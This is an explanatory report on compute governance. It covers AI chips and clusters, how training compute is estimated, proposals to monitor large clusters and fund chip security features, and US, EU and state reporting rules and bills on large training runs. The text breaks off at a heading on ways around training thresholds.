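# Compute governance: monitoring large AI training clusters and publicly funding security features in AI chips

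## Why computing power is a target for regulation

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power, which includes both the chips and the calculations they perform to train or run AI models. Governments already subsidise chip factories, pay for academic access to supercomputers, restrict exports of advanced chips and, in some jurisdictions, require developers to report very large training runs. Two further proposals are for governments to monitor the largest concentrations of AI chips and to fund security features inside the chips. Both depend on the claim that compute is easier to regulate than anything else that goes into an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this claim.

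### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the largest supplier, calls its chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they developed from. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

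The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP counts the total work in a job, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip does it. As a rough rule, halving the precision with which a chip represents each number doubles its speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which implies about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents".

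Developers connect thousands of chips with fast networking to form a cluster, so that the chips can work on one task. A data centre may hold one or more clusters. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network links them.

During training, a model processes a vast body of text or other data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services produce billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that inference takes up most AI compute. Their figures were already dated. Google reported that inference accounted for 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's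 cloud division estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. Even so, a regulator who finds a large cluster cannot assume it is being used for training.

### Who makes the chips and who uses them

ASML, a Dutch equipment maker, is the only company that builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Its customers include foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon send TSMC files that describe each chip's physical layout. Designing a leading chip takes a year or more, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS. TSMC makes the processor and packages it with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. US export controls restricted Huawei's access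 to TSMC, and its Ascend chips, roughly 6% of the AI chips of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

Server makers mount the finished chips, often eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors and network cards. A data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider rents out computing time on the machines, and an AI developer uses that time to train and run models. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, rents out capacity and develops models. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, and uses some of them, while other developers use the rest. SpaceX disclosed in a stock-market filing that it was training its own model, Grok 5, there and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 2 and an older site (quoted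 in Willison, 2026).

The division of roles matters for regulation because the operator knows how much power a building draws and which chips it contains, while the developer knows what model the chips are training. Ownership is also more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also reports that the leading frontier developers, which build the most capable models, together probably used less than half of the world total. A government that monitored the five owners would see most of the hardware, but also much activity unrelated to frontier models.

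### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues argue in two steps: compute matters a great deal to what AI systems can do, and governments can feasibly regulate it.

They base the first step on scaling laws, the finding that a model's score on its training objective, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably as developers use more compute. Developers have accordingly increased the compute behind notable AI systems by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling it about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate of five times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting particular abilities, which can appear suddenly. Training compute therefore indicates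 only roughly how capable a model will be, and even less reliably how dangerous it is.

The second step depends on four properties of compute. The first is that compute is *detectable*, because large clusters are industrial facilities. Sastry and colleagues cite a planned Amazon system of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, networking and storage. Such sites need land, construction permits and a grid connection or power plant. An owner could hide one underground or inside another factory, at extra expense, and outsiders who can see a site can still learn little from it about the work inside.

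Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and two users cannot use the same chip-hour. Data and algorithms lack these features because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A trained model is just as easy to copy once its parameters leak. However, keeping determined buyers out of the chip market has proved harder than denying a user access to a chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

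Compute is *quantifiable* too. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. There is no similar way to measure the talent of a research team.

The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*. A government that can influence ASML, TSMC or Nvidia can affect most of the world's supply without dealing with thousands of buyers. Concentration also makes security features in chips worth considering, since a feature that one or two designers adopt would reach most new hardware. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. Epoch AI's figure for late 2025 is about two-thirds of AI computing capacity, but that total includes custom chips such as Google's, so the two numbers do not show that Nvidia's share fell. Chip fabrication remains as concentrated as it was.

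The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that a warehouse of chips is easier to regulate than a file anyone can copy.

Most product regulation deals with sale and use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well, but think them insufficient for the most severe risks. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, particularly after a theft or a public release. Some harms also don't depend on how widely a model is used. For example, one user who obtained a design for a new pathogen could pass it to many others. Training happens earlier, on a large scale and by few organizations. As a precedent for regulating inputs, Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons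 Convention, which covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

### The authors' warning

Computing power has four properties that make regulation feasible, but they do not make it desirable. In a summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called compute governance a double-edged sword and wrote that "some things are better ungoverned". Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets. Companies seeking to capture their regulator and officials seeking power would want control over large amounts of compute, and such control could help authoritarian governments entrench themselves.

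Regulating compute is also the wrong way to address some risks. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous specialised model trained with that little compute would also cover many harmless ones. As algorithms and chips improve, it takes less compute to reach any given level of ability.

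Heim and colleagues proposed limits on compute governance. They recommended that rules exclude small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, and that cloud providers rely where possible on information they already hold, such as chip-hours and the type of chip a customer rents. They wanted governments to reserve preventive controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, review the thresholds regularly, and allow appeals to the courts. They also acknowledged a conflict of interest, since several of the nineteen contributors to the full paper worked at OpenAI, and called suspicion on that account healthy. They said that many of the mechanisms in the paper had received only cursory study. The paper is best read as a strong argument that compute is the most tractable input to regulate, but it makes a much weaker case for any particular scheme.

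### Estimating training compute

Two standard formulas connect a model to the hardware that trained it. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

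The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 100 days on 29,000 chips, assuming each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation. Each chip would then deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A single chip would need almost 8,000 years. At the H100's release price, the 29,000 chips would cost nearly $1 billion. They would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server.

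The result depends on its assumptions. If the developer trains in 8-bit precision at the same utilisation, it needs half as many chips. A developer could spread the work over a year and use about 7,900 chips. A limit on cluster size alone therefore cannot cap the size of a training run, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer.

The formula based on the model requires facts that developers often keep secret. The hardware formula matters more for monitoring because an outsider can sometimes estimate the facts it uses. When both sets of facts are missing, analysts use cruder evidence. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* lists the cost of training and a model's benchmark scores among the bases for estimates of training computation.

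xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings. The estimate is very uncertain because, as Epoch AI explains, it draws largely on company statements that are often vague. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2026 have passed 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Under the worked example's assumptions, the whole site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two days and repeat Grok 4's training in about ten. These are minimum times, since several companies share the site and its buildings may not form a single cluster. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled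 every seven months since August 2024.

### Seeing, checking and restricting

Sastry and colleagues group the uses of compute governance under visibility, allocation and enforcement. For monitoring and chip security, a more useful division is between seeing what compute is used for, checking claims about that use, and restricting it.

Governments can learn who has large amounts of compute and what they do with it in several ways. They can require companies to report their clusters, require cloud providers to identify who is renting through know-your-customer checks, and study satellite images. Reports are useful mainly when the companies that file them have little reason to lie.

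Suppose the operator of a cluster declares that its chips spent the month answering customers' questions. A verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, wants evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. This evidence is hard to get because the operator controls the machines that would produce it and has trade secrets and customer data to protect.

Restricting compute means preventing certain people from using it, or preventing certain uses. Export controls restrict chips by destination. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that could connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, and a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would have to operate together before a risky training run could begin.

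A policy can perform one of these functions without the others. An export ban restricts sales but doesn't show regulators how buyers use the chips they already have. A signed record from a chip could help prove what software the chip ran without blocking any of it. But hardware that can check a rule may need only modest changes to enforce it, so buyers have reason to ask what else a security feature could do.

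## What experts have proposed as intermediate goals

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific and easier to act on than "reduce existential AI accident risk", but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples, from global health and development, are better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. Monitoring large AI clusters fits the definition because a government could do it through reporting rules, satellite images or inspections. Public funding for chip security also fits because the money could go to grants, prizes or government laboratories.

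Funders looked for intermediate goals because they could not tell which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he recalled writing about two years earlier that it was hard to know which goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Within a year, he himself went from weakly favouring subsidies for chip manufacturing to weakly expecting them to do net harm, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner.

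### The Rethink Priorities survey

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy. It sent questions to 229 people it had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 responded. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority.) Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 potential intermediate goals, and suggested others. They also described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for getting through the development of transformative AI with good long-term results. Finally, Rethink Priorities asked them how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

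Rethink Priorities' public announcement from March 2023 does not list the 53 goals or report any ratings. A summary of the results is in an online folder, which at first readers could open only on request. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept its policy on what readers may share. The public pages give no rating for monitoring large clusters or for government spending on chip security, so the survey can serve here only as evidence of how people searched for goals, not of which goals they preferred.

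A co-author of the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also commented that it predates ChatGPT and the policy opportunities that followed, and that readers might notice "odd omissions". Even so, Rethink Priorities reported in 2023 that the results had informed key decision-makers.

### Two lists of US policies

Muehlhauser published his 12 ideas in April 2023 as personal guesses about what would reduce existential risk. Several concern compute. He proposed that the US government track chips above a certain capability and require a licence to assemble large numbers of them. He argued that without tracking, developers could escape other rules by using undeclared compute.

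He also wanted the government to require security features on cutting-edge chips. Such features could check compliance with export controls and domestic rules, monitor a chip's activity without leaking trade secrets, limit how chips connect to one another, or shut chips down remotely. Updates to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, could add these features to chips already in use, though some would be harder to tamper with if built into the silicon. For emergencies, he suggested that large clusters have a power cutoff switch with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres had no such switch.

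Muehlhauser proposed requiring chip security by law and did not ask the government to pay for it. He suggested public funding for research on aligning and evaluating AI models and on defensive information security, the last of which could arguably include some work on chips. He cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could turn out to do net harm, and that many experts opposed each one. He disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, without pay or shares.

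Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on an economics blog, reprinted the list and objected that the chip requirement looked like a plan for total surveillance of computers and would drive activity underground. Muehlhauser's proposal covered only cutting-edge chips, so it would have exempted ordinary computers. But the objection applies to any scheme whose threshold stays fixed while consumer hardware gets faster.

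*Early US policy priorities for AGI* gives a more recent list. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, wrote it as a guest post for the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with it. Marsh was entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies for preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people): a chip registry, a plan to convert data centres to "inference-only" use, and a new congressional committee.

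The registry would record the location and owner of every AI chip above a threshold. Marsh thought the government could start with its intelligence agencies and its existing powers to demand information from companies. Marsh also expected AI companies to fight any agreement that meant unplugging their chips, since inference is their main source of revenue. Under the conversion plan, the government would pay for working designs of a package that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. It would then test the package on small data centres, require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion, and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

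The two lists have different purposes. Muehlhauser wanted the US to regulate first and then persuade other countries to follow, because he had seen no proposal for a new global institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. Marsh wanted the US to start planning at once for a deal with China. Both writers recommend tracking chips, which suggests that the idea does not depend on either strategy. Both were also ambivalent about export controls on chips. Marsh's reason was that the controls deny China computing power but also encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to find, and push China to build its own supply chain.

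### Surveys of specialists

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security most deserved funding. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey included several kinds of hardware research but excluded policy, so it did not cover whether governments should monitor clusters.

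Participants chose the fields they knew and rated research areas in them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. They rated importance by judging whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They rated tractability by judging whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings by multiplying each area's average importance and tractability ratings.

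| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 34 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 3.57 | 3.57 | 48 |
| Hardware-integrated monitoring and verification | 3.57 | 3.50 | 49 |
| Chips that compute on encrypted data | 3.57 | 3.00 | 61 |

Confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to hide code and data even from the machine's owner, did best of the five. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that it was critical but too hard for a small budget, and recommended coordinated programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years. No other survey comes as close to an endorsement of public money for chip security. However, the questionnaire described confidential computing as a way to keep models secret and safe from tampering, so a respondent who cared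 only about preventing theft could rate it highly and still oppose government monitoring.

The ratings for hardware monitoring are too few to support firm conclusions. Six or seven people scored each area in the table, and hardware monitoring and tamper-evidence were among the ten areas with the most disagreement. If three of the seven raters had each given hardware monitoring one more point for importance, its average would have reached 4, or "agree".

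The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed a different group, national security professionals ranging from former Under Secretaries in the US government to retired generals and admirals. They answered 70 questions about AI's effects on the military, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would still push for US leadership in AI. Of the 42 who completed a section on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce AI's cyber risks. The results show support for regulation among people outside the AI safety community, but the institute's summary reports no finding on compute or chips, so they do not show that those people would regulate hardware.

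### How much the surveys can show

All these groups are small, and the organisers selected them. Rethink Priorities looked for people who knew longtermist AI governance, a subject that someone who considers extreme AI risk negligible has little reason to learn. People who responded may also differ from those who didn't. About 47% of the people Rethink Priorities contacted responded, compared with one in ten for O'Brien and colleagues. GovAI's *New Survey*, a 2023 poll about safety practices at AI companies, had a response rate of 55%, but from only 92 invitations.

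The sources are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources. Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey and helped fund Rethink Priorities. Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, referred his readers to that survey, and Rethink Priorities then planned research on his ideas about compute.

A survey like this can show which options informed people are considering, where they disagree and where money might go next, but it can't show that a policy works. A rating of whether to fund a goal combines the goal's value, its cost and its chance of success, so two people can give the same score for opposite reasons. Judging the two goals requires examining the arguments for them.

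### How monitoring is supposed to reduce risk

BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* gives the core argument that if governments can see large concentrations of compute, they can enforce domestic rules and check compliance with treaties. The full argument has five steps, each with its own assumption.

1. A developer needs a large cluster to train a frontier model. This assumes that the most dangerous models will keep coming from the largest training runs.
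2. A government that watches large clusters learns who could be training such a model. This assumes that few large clusters stay hidden and that operators cannot pass off training as other work.
3. The government acts on what it learns, for instance by requiring safety tests or stronger security. This assumes that it has the legal power, the staff and tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.
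4. The developer complies instead of moving abroad. This assumes that other countries adopt similar rules or that moving is too costly.
5. Rival governments that can check each other's clusters agree to limits that neither would accept on trust. This assumes that fear of cheating, more than the wish to win, stands in the way of a deal.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisory board, supports the start of this chain by describing compute as both necessary for frontier AI and detectable. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, takes the chain furthest in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Belfield proposed that countries require reports on how data centres are used, and that an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency harmonise and monitor the national rules. A "Secure Chips Agreement",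 modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency by controlling the spread of advanced chips.

If each of the five assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But monitoring can still be useful if some of them are false, because a government that knew who ran the largest clusters would have earlier warning of new capabilities even if no treaty followed.

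The assumption about rival governments is the hardest to test in advance. Marsh pointed out that a country confident of winning a race has less reason to negotiate, so a policy that strengthens the US position could make a deal less likely. Marsh's case for starting early is stronger, because it holds whether or not a deal is close. Each year there are more chips to find, and China depends less on a supply chain the US can observe.

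### Why the government would pay for chip security

Chips that produce trustworthy records of their own use could give a rival government evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. The case for developing them holds only if cheaper methods, such as inspectors and power meters, would not be enough.

The case for public funding also assumes that companies will not develop the features themselves. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes AI security as a market failure because a developer that spends enough to keep out state-backed Chinese hackers risks falling behind its competitors. The commercial case for verification is probably even weaker, since customers will pay to protect their own data but gain little from a feature that lets a government check on them. A legal requirement like Muehlhauser's would shift the cost to chipmakers, but it would work only once someone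 had a good enough design.

Public funding for chip security could backfire if it mostly paid for faster chips. Muehlhauser warned of a similar risk with loosely defined grants for alignment research, which could widen the gap between what AI can do and what safety methods can handle. The security features must also withstand tampering by owners who have physical access to the chips and a strong motive to break them, and they must be in enough of the world's chips to matter. New designs won't secure the millions of chips already installed, so Marsh wanted a package that technicians could fit to existing data centres, with trials on small ones first.

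## Reporting rules for large training runs and clusters

The simplest way for a government to monitor AI computing is to make companies report it. Any such rule must specify who reports, what triggers the duty, what the report contains, who receives it and who checks it. In 2023 the United States ordered reports on both large training runs and large clusters, but it rescinded the order less than fifteen months later. The laws enacted in the European Union, California and New York apply to companies that train models and do not require anyone to report a cluster.

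### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023).

One set of reports came from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and explain how they protected both from attackers. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological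 sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which the protein model AlphaFold 2 would not have reached.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 Gbit/s, and could together in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The links could be indirect. If machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

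### How many chips the cluster threshold meant

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10^20. They would cost $3.4 billion at the chip's release price, and their servers would draw nearly 130 megawatts, not counting cooling.

However, the order did not specify a precision. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that half the numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them. At those speeds, about 25,000 chips would be enough. An owner with 60,000 H100s could therefore have argued either that it had to report or that it did not.

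The two triggers also applied in different cases. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. A developer with 29,000 H100s could do the same run in 100 days, and would have to report the model to the government but not the cluster. The cluster report did not depend on any particular training run, so officials could use it to learn who was able to train a frontier model before anyone had started.

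### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

The job of collecting the reports fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls. It began on January 26, 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024). The procedure would have worked as follows:

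1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out, or plans within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a cluster above the threshold.
2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven quarters in a row.

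The reporting duty covered US citizens and residents, anyone located in the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a trivial amount of work for a business that can afford a billion dollars' worth of chips.

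BIS also revised the definition of a cluster. It excluded sparse speeds and specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is how chipmakers count. It still did not specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could mean either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s. It raised the required networking speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. Under the original wording, an owner could have stayed below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings.

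The proposed rule's weak point was verification. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, which lets the government inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony. The rule used none of these powers and provided only for written questions and answers. All the topics those questions had to cover were about models. BIS could have added questions about a cluster's location and size, but the rule did not require it to, even though the executive order had demanded that information.

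AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024. President Donald Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the engineering behind such policies, treats the order as proof that governments can administer compute reporting. This seems to overstate the evidence, because the government surveyed only a few companies it had already identified, and a single survey cannot show how the quarterly system would have handled a company that wanted to stay hidden.

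The federal government currently uses classified tests of hacking ability, rather than training compute, to decide which new models qualify for voluntary review. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly than counting training operations does, but it requires a model that is at least partly trained.

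### The laws in Europe and the US states

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. GPT-4, which Belfield says took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

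California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

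Under SB 53, developers above the compute threshold that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that reach only the compute threshold publish a less detailed report. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach", since the law sets no standard the disclosures must meet. Developers must also report serious incidents. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the severity of the incident.

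Neither state's law covers clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that both laws place duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that provide compute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The European presumption also applies to a model and its developer. A company could build a cluster of 100,000 H100s in California today and rent it out without having to file any report with the state under SB 53.

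### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals for a federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them and finds a similar structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, compulsory evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would use compute.

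The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses training compute to decide whom to regulate. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. How strict a developer's duties are then depends on its revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that large developers would register with the regulator and pay for a yearly independent audit, while very large ones would also answer to a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. Penalties would reach $1 million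 a day. The summary lists no duty to give notice before a training run and no duties for cluster owners, so on both points the July bill would require less than BIS sought in 2024. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That control would apply after the developer has already used the compute.

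The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest input to measure, so this power could lead to a cap on compute, not only a duty to report it. A cap would give companies a much stronger reason to understate their figures. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

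The table compares the rules whose compute triggers are settled in a published text.

| Rule | Training trigger (operations) | Cluster trigger | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | 10^20 per second, over 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | Rescinded |
| BIS rule | 10^26 in one run | 10^20 per second, over 300 Gbit/s | Proposed under the rescinded order |
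| EU AI Act | 10^25 (a presumption) | None | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | None | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26, including later modifications | None | Bill |

State law is also still changing. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that California legislators opened their new session in December with bills that include independent oversight of frontier developers. A separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, however large its training run. The state laws have no such exemption. Under the draft's rules, a start-up with no product yet could spend a billion dollars on a training run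 and still be exempt.

### Know-your-customer checks

Developers often rent their chips, so governments can also get information from cloud providers. Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to propose rules for US cloud providers with foreign customers. A provider would report the customer's identity whenever a foreign person used its service for a training run that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own definition, this meant runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to verify each foreign account holder's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and report large training runs to the US provider. Biden's notice to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, based these rules on an existing national emergency over malicious hacking.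 That legal basis helps explain why the rules covered only foreign customers and required no checks on Americans renting the same clusters.

Know-your-customer checks in banking have the same purpose. In the version for compute, a provider would establish who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. According to Ansari, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings when the total reaches set fractions of the regulatory threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's code or data.

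The usage level that should trigger a warning is hard to set because the provider may not know the customer's numerical precision or utilisation. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. To be certain of catching every such run, the provider would have to assume 8-bit precision at full utilisation, which lowers the figure to 14 million hours. A company that rents 10,000 H100s to run a chatbot would reach that in two months without training anything, so a warning can only be a reason to ask the customer about its usage.

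Customers can also divide their work among providers. Someone who needs 69 million chip-hours could stay below a warning threshold of 14 million by using five providers, or below one of 40 million by using two. The customer could train with the first provider for a few weeks, save the parameters and continue with the next, so the providers' machines would not have to be linked over a slow long-distance network. To catch this, providers would have to pool their totals and know when customers with different names have the same owner. Customers could still avoid detection by using providers in countries without such a rule.

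The checks don't cover companies that own their chips, because those companies have no provider to report them. This is a large gap, because some of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, such as Google, train frontier models on their own hardware. A duty to report clusters would cover these companies, which is a good reason to treat the two measures as a pair. The laws now in force in California and Europe rely on the developer's own declaration in place of both measures.

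### Four ways around a training threshold

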